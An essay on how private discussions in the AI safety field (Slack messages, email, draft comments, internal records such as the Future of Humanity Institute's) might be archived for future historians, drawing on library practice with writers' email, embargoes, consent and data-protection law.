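The gap in the AI safety record is arguably nothing unusual, since historians of earlier sciences also had to wait for private papers, sometimes for decades. For example, Charles Darwin had published nothing on natural selection when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay on it in 1858. Darwin's friends then presented part of his unpublished 1844 essay and part of an 1857 letter to the American botanist Asa Gray, which showed that he had thought of it first. Dating the idea by publication would have been a mistake, and a historian of AI could make the same one today.

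Darwin's papers also had gaps. The letter Wallace sent with his essay does not survive, and historians still argue about when Darwin received it. Heirs, like companies, can be selective about what they publish. Darwin's family cut passages about religion from his autobiography before publishing it in 1887, and the full text did not appear until 1958.

A future historian of AI safety may be better off in some respects. People now write down far more than they did in 1858, and their messages carry exact times. Musk's lawsuit made emails public after about nine years, sooner than many families have allowed access to a scientist's letters. Email between researchers at different organisations is still quite like posted letters, because each researcher has a copy.

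The comparison with scientists' letters is much weaker for messages inside a company. A letter belonged to the person who received it. Gray could keep Darwin's letter whatever Darwin wanted, and Darwin kept a copy. The two sets of papers then passed to different heirs and libraries, so one careless or protective family could not destroy everything. When two employees of an AI laboratory argue on Slack, their employer holds both sides. The employees normally lose access to the messages when they leave, and their families cannot inherit them.

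The employer's interests also differ from an heir's. A family may want to protect a scientist's reputation, but it often gains from giving the papers to a library, and its fear of embarrassment tends to fade with each generation. A company may delete old messages or keep them closed to protect trade secrets and to avoid giving future opponents in court anything to quote. If the company fails or is sold, the new owner may have no interest in the archive. Industrial laboratories of the twentieth century are a closer comparison than Darwin, because their historians have also depended on what the company kept and whom it let in. But paper notebooks could sit forgotten in a storeroom for fifty years and still be legible, while an account that nobody pays for or transfers may be gone within weeks.

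The delay may also do more harm in this field. Darwin's full autobiography was not published until 1958, but the wait did not harm biology. Many AI safety researchers expect the most important decisions about AI to be made within a few years. Someone choosing a project in 2026 would benefit from knowing why a similar one failed in 2020, but an explanation published in 2060 would help only historians.

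## Can private discussions be preserved without exposing the people in them?

Libraries have long accepted private papers on the condition that certain parts stay closed for years. Archivists now do the same with email, and a research group could do it with its Slack messages or the comments on its drafts. This works best for small collections whose owners prepared them in advance. Libraries with large email collections have struggled to open them to readers.

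### How archivists protect private papers

*Appraising, processing, and providing access to email in contemporary literary archives* (Schneider, Adams and colleagues) describes how five libraries handled the email of five writers. All the libraries used ePADD, free software from Stanford University that sorts a mailbox by correspondent, searches it for sensitive subjects and lets archivists label messages they want to restrict.

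An embargo can protect people by keeping material closed until a set date or somebody's death. Stanford closed sensitive messages in the email of the American poet Robert Creeley for 80 years, which the ePADD software counts from the date of each message. Donors can also vet their papers. One of ePADD's developers told the Library of Congress (2014) that donors could use the software to restrict messages, or leave them out, before handing over the rest. Salman Rushdie asked Emory University to keep all his correspondence closed until he had approved it. Archivists opened every email on one of his computers, printed those that seemed acceptable or doubtful, and gave him the paper copies to check. They finished that computer in 2009, but almost ten years later they had not processed the rest of his digital papers.

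ePADD can hide everything in an email except the date, the correspondents and the names of people, places and organisations, whereas redaction usually blacks out only the sensitive words. Stanford publishes this version of Creeley's email online. Anyone who wants the full text must normally visit the reading room, but Stanford has sent copies to a remote researcher who asked for Creeley's correspondence with one person.

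Archivists can also record interviews. The interviewee decides what to say and can ask the archive to keep the recording closed for a time.

### Ian McEwan's 80,000 emails

The Harry Ransom Center, a library at the University of Texas, acquired the novelist Ian McEwan's archive in 2014. It included about 80,000 emails from 1997 to 2014, exchanged with more than 13,000 correspondents. McEwan wanted material about certain people and personal subjects kept closed during his lifetime and his wife's.

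Staff started work on the email in the summer of 2017. They first tried to tidy the whole list of correspondents, gave up, and concentrated on the few hundred who had written most often. Next they searched for passport, tax and bank card numbers. Standard search patterns produced too many false matches, since British tax numbers can look like American social security numbers, so they compiled a list of the family's real numbers and restricted every email that contained one.

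McEwan's personal requests took much longer. His assistant had removed some correspondence before the library received it, so a search for messages to or from one person on his list found nothing, but many other emails discussed that person. Software could not reliably find these because people use nicknames and euphemisms when writing to friends, so the staff had to read the messages in full. They flagged nearly 1,000 emails, a little over 1% of the total.

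The library planned to open the rest in 2019 on a single computer in its reading room, with wireless access and downloads disabled. Researchers would have to sign an agreement not to take screenshots or print anything. But in 2025, eleven years after the library bought the archive, a spokesperson said that the emails still had not been processed because of "challenges in capacity", according to GovTech's *Internet Era Poses a Challenge for University Archivists*, an article first published in The Atlantic. The British Library bought the poet Wendy Cope's archive in 2011, and her 25,000 or so emails were also still waiting for review.

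At its 2019 rate, the LessWrong Slack would have produced more messages in a year than McEwan's archive holds for 17 years. A laboratory's workspace must be far larger. Callum McKean, the British Library's lead digital curator, suggested that archives could publish only a list of who wrote to whom and when, then review conversations when researchers asked for them. That would save a lot of work, but researchers would be less likely to find things they hadn't known to look for. The list could also expose people. If it showed that an OpenAI employee wrote to a journalist forty times in one month, it would reveal the contact the employee most wanted to hide.

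### Slack and Discord

Archivists have less experience with chat. When an LGBT student group at Queens College in New York moved its communal diary from paper notebooks to Discord around 2019, the college's archivists did not know whether to take screenshots or look for a way to export the text. Much of the practical guidance on Slack comes from IT departments. In its *Slack* guidance, the University of Michigan tells owners of free workspaces to export their public channels and copy anything else they need into text documents.

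The largest research collection, *Discord Unveiled* (2025), contains about 2.05 billion messages that 4.7 million people posted on 3,167 public servers between 2015 and 2024. The messages were collected through Discord's API and anonymised. They come from about a tenth of the servers that Discord lists for anyone to join, and from no private ones. The anonymity protects the people who wrote the messages, but it would make it hard for a historian to find out who first raised an objection.

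### What became of the Future of Humanity Institute's records

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, closed on 16 April 2024 after the Faculty of Philosophy decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. A landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website the same day, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Little seems to remain at the original address, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page.

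Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's published work is safe because people copied it. Its *Archived Papers*, part of a new website, gathers 26 technical reports and 13 other pieces that were hard or impossible to find elsewhere. The site also links to the Internet Archive's snapshots of the institute's old website. Volunteers used such snapshots to compile Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*.

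Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He described it as an oral history from some of the members, neither unbiased nor complete. The institute deposited it in Oxford's research repository on 12 April 2024, four days before closing (Future of Humanity Institute, 2024). Sandberg (2024) had to cite the institute's first newsletter, from April 2006, through the Internet Archive. The staff had lost the ability to update their website in 2022, so they could not have counted on using it to publish anything in the last two years.

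We know of no library that has announced a deposit of the institute's internal papers or email. Historians should start by asking the Oxford University Archives. Some of this material would be valuable because it could show what early readers objected to in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A manuscript circulated at a conference in January 2011, and a study group discussed later drafts, but the published book does not include their objections. Sandberg described the whiteboards in the seminar room as "the shared brains of FHI". His report includes a photograph of one from April 2008, covered in his calculations about whether particle accelerators could destroy a planet. What was written on the others is lost unless someone photographed them.

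The reasons for the closure are also uncertain. Sandberg blamed the faculty for a "gradual suffocation" by bureaucracy, but he admitted that the institute had not invested enough in its relationship with the faculty. Staff joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant paid into their account. If the university has kept such emails, outsiders have some chance of seeing them, because British universities, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, must answer freedom of information requests, though they may refuse to release personal information.

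Interviews fill part of the gap. Besides Sandberg's report, the record includes Ough's book chapter, *The misfit prodigy*, which quotes former members, and the 17 interviews with people across the field in 2023 and 2024. These accounts were collected for publication, so participants had reason to leave out anything they did not want colleagues to read. People might speak more frankly in interviews that stayed closed for ten or twenty years.

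### Proposals for AI companies

We know of no proposal that AI companies should preserve their internal records for historians. Two LessWrong posts come closest, but they are about preserving the AI systems themselves. *Model Weight Preservation is not enough* argues, mainly out of concern for the systems' own welfare, that developers should store enough to recreate the state of each AI. It suggests spending about 0.1% of the cost of running the system on this, and mentions historical records as a side benefit. *Proof of retention* proposes that companies use established cryptographic methods to prove to an auditor that they still have their retired models.

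A company could adapt that idea for its memos by sealing an archive and publishing a short code calculated from the files. If anyone altered a file, the code would no longer match, so historians who opened the archive decades later could confirm that it was the original. The code could also settle who had an idea first, since it would show that a document existed when the code was published. The code could not show whether the company had left out embarrassing files before sealing the archive.

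### What a group can do now

A reading group or small research organisation doesn't need a library to start. Its members could take the following steps:

- Export the workspace before Slack deletes its older messages. The export should come before any change to the retention settings, because Slack runs its deletions every day. On most plans, the export includes only the latest version of each canvas, Slack's type of shared document.
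- Ask members for permission when they join, and let them name channels or messages to leave out. This is much easier than finding them ten years later.
- Name a custodian and a successor, and make sure both can get into the accounts. An archivist at New York University told The Atlantic's writer that he had been locked out of several dead public figures' email because they had never shared their passwords.
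- Agree a release date. If messages open ten years after someone sent them, one from March 2026 opens in March 2036, and the group never has to release everything at once.
- Save email in MBOX, a common format for mailboxes that ePADD can read and the British Library prefers.

A group that wants to give its records to a library should ask for a written copy of the library's rules. Boczar found in *Starting with the Digital Doesn't Make it Easier* that poor communication between a library's departments can leave donors unsure how the library will process their digital records.

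Authors can also publish a draft's comments with the finished text. MIRI did so for the 2021 conversations, with names and dates, and others could copy its layout. Someone has to collect the comments before the document closes, because readers can see resolved comments and earlier versions only in Google Docs. The author should ask the commenters for permission, since they may have been blunt because they expected nobody else to read their comments.

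LessWrong now lets authors share drafts for comment. In 2019 its developers were considering letting authors publish those comments along with the post, but it is unclear whether authors can do this now. Until that is clear, the safest course is to copy the comments into an appendix by hand.

### People who never agreed

One person's chat archive can contain more messages from other people than from its owner. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of how well AI can imitate someone, used 434,085 messages from its author's own accounts. The author had sent 38.9% of them, and the other 265,000 or so came from some of the 2,949 other people in the conversations. The author planned to destroy the processed messages when the study ended, which would protect those people but leave historians without that archive. *LINE Conversation History Retrieval for Personal Memory RAG* (2026) describes a similar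 experiment with one researcher's chat history. The researcher sent parts of it to OpenAI's servers and acknowledged that the other people had never explicitly agreed to this.

Archivists can answer that letters have always reached libraries this way, because the recipient owned the paper. They make up for the missing consent by restricting access to material that could hurt people. In Creeley's email, for example, Stanford's staff found a message to a university department's mailing list with minutes that discussed named job applicants. They closed it for 80 years, after which the applicants would presumably be dead.

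However, the donor usually sets the conditions. McEwan could protect the people he was worried about, but nobody could realistically ask all 13,000 correspondents about their own concerns. Protection also depends on the tact of whoever reads the archive. The scholar Jacquelyn Ardam searched the writer Susan Sontag's computer for "Annie" and found emails confirming a relationship with the photographer Annie Leibovitz, which Sontag had denied. Ardam chose not to publish everything she found, but another researcher might have.

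AI safety is a small field whose members still apply for jobs with one another. Removing the names from a discussion of a paper would not hide much from colleagues who knew who worked on it. An 80-year embargo would protect everyone, but by then the people who could learn most from the discussion would also be dead. A Slack group of a dozen people can ask every member for permission, which McEwan's archivists couldn't do. If one person refuses, the group can remove that person's messages, though some replies will then make less sense.

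Open chat groups are harder to judge, since members may not know who is reading. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises work by Sehat and Kaminski on researchers who collected messages from closed chats, including some who joined groups during Brazil's 2018 elections without identifying themselves. To decide whether such a chat is public, Sehat and Kaminski suggested considering its size, its subject, whether people can find the invitation in a public index, and what members expect. By those tests, a Discord server with thousands of members and an advertised link is more public than a private channel of eight, though members of the larger server may still not expect anyone to quote them years later.

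### The right to have data deleted

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has largely kept, lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data. There are exceptions, including archiving in the public interest. Schneider and colleagues note that archivists and curators must decide for themselves what that phrase covers, and that this can take a lot of time.

The exception helps a national library with legal staff much more than a volunteer who keeps an old Slack export on a laptop. The volunteer cannot assume that a court would treat the laptop as an archive. Removing people's messages on request would avoid most disputes, but people may be most likely to ask when their messages show that they were wrong about something important.

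Privacy law also gives organisations a reason to keep less data. The University of York's *Slack data retention policy* limits how long the university keeps messages, partly to reduce the work of answering freedom of information requests and requests from people to see the data it holds about them. But the same law requires platforms to let users download their own data, so a researcher can save a copy of some discussions even if the group's owner does nothing.

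### Ideas that might be dangerous

Some private documents may contain information hazards, and an archive can restrict these more tightly than the rest. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a LessWrong post, proposed a similar store for current research. Anyone could submit work too sensitive to publish, but only approved people could read it, and only a handful could read the most sensitive parts. Contracts would bind readers to secrecy.

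The user asked about a dozen people in the field, who thought the idea might be useful if it became popular but said it didn't solve a problem they had. The user found "zero enthusiastic takers" for the coordinating work, and also expected that staff of large organisations would submit only what they would have been willing to publish anyway. A commenter thought a simpler shared workspace would do better, since at least three people had been frustrated enough to write posts about the problem.

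An archive would need less daily work than that system, because nobody would have to match researchers with relevant documents. But someone would eventually have to decide what to release. McEwan's archivists could find his passport number because they knew what it was, but recognising a paragraph that would help someone build a more powerful AI would take the time of a busy expert.

A fixed release date doesn't solve this either. Ten years may be long enough for a trick that improves today's models, because other researchers will probably have discovered it by then. But Soares doubted that anyone could identify the dangerous insights in MIRI's research in advance. For research like that, a list of titles, dates, participants and outcomes would reveal little and still save other people from repeating the failures. Conjecture's secret projects would need even more caution, since a title alone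 might be a clue.

### People who expect an archive

People who know that someone will read their messages later may write less, or write for that reader. Some employers tell staff to expect such readers. GSA's *Slack records* page, written for a technology team in the US government, reminds employees that the public can request their messages under freedom of information law, and tells them to treat Slack as a public forum in which they have no privacy. People who follow that advice will not use Slack to say that a project is failing because their manager misunderstood it.

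The usual answer is to promise to keep the record closed until it can do little harm. Archiving only some channels also leaves members free to speak elsewhere. Participants in the 2021 conversations knew that MIRI might publish what they wrote, but they still conceded points and wrote half-formed objections.

But the promise binds only the people who make it. A court can order a group to hand over its documents before the release date its members chose, and Brockman's journal reached a jury although he presumably never meant anyone to see it. A junior researcher who depends on the other members for references also has more to lose than the participants in 2021, who were well known and used to arguing in public. Anyone who is worried can use disappearing messages on Signal instead, and the archive will then contain only what people felt safe saying in it, as the Extropians' public list did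 once the Singularitarians had a closed one.

A group that deleted all its discussions would have no record of why it had rejected an idea when a new member proposed it again two years later. Some organisations still recommend regular deletion. The University of Washington, for example, advises its staff to delete channels on a regular schedule so that the remaining conversations stay manageable.

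None of these examples measures how much people hold back. A researcher whose message will be opened in 2036 may hardly think about its release, unlike an employee who expects a journalist to request a message next month. A group could find out how much its own members hold back by asking them whether they have moved any conversations elsewhere, once before it starts keeping an archive and again a year later.
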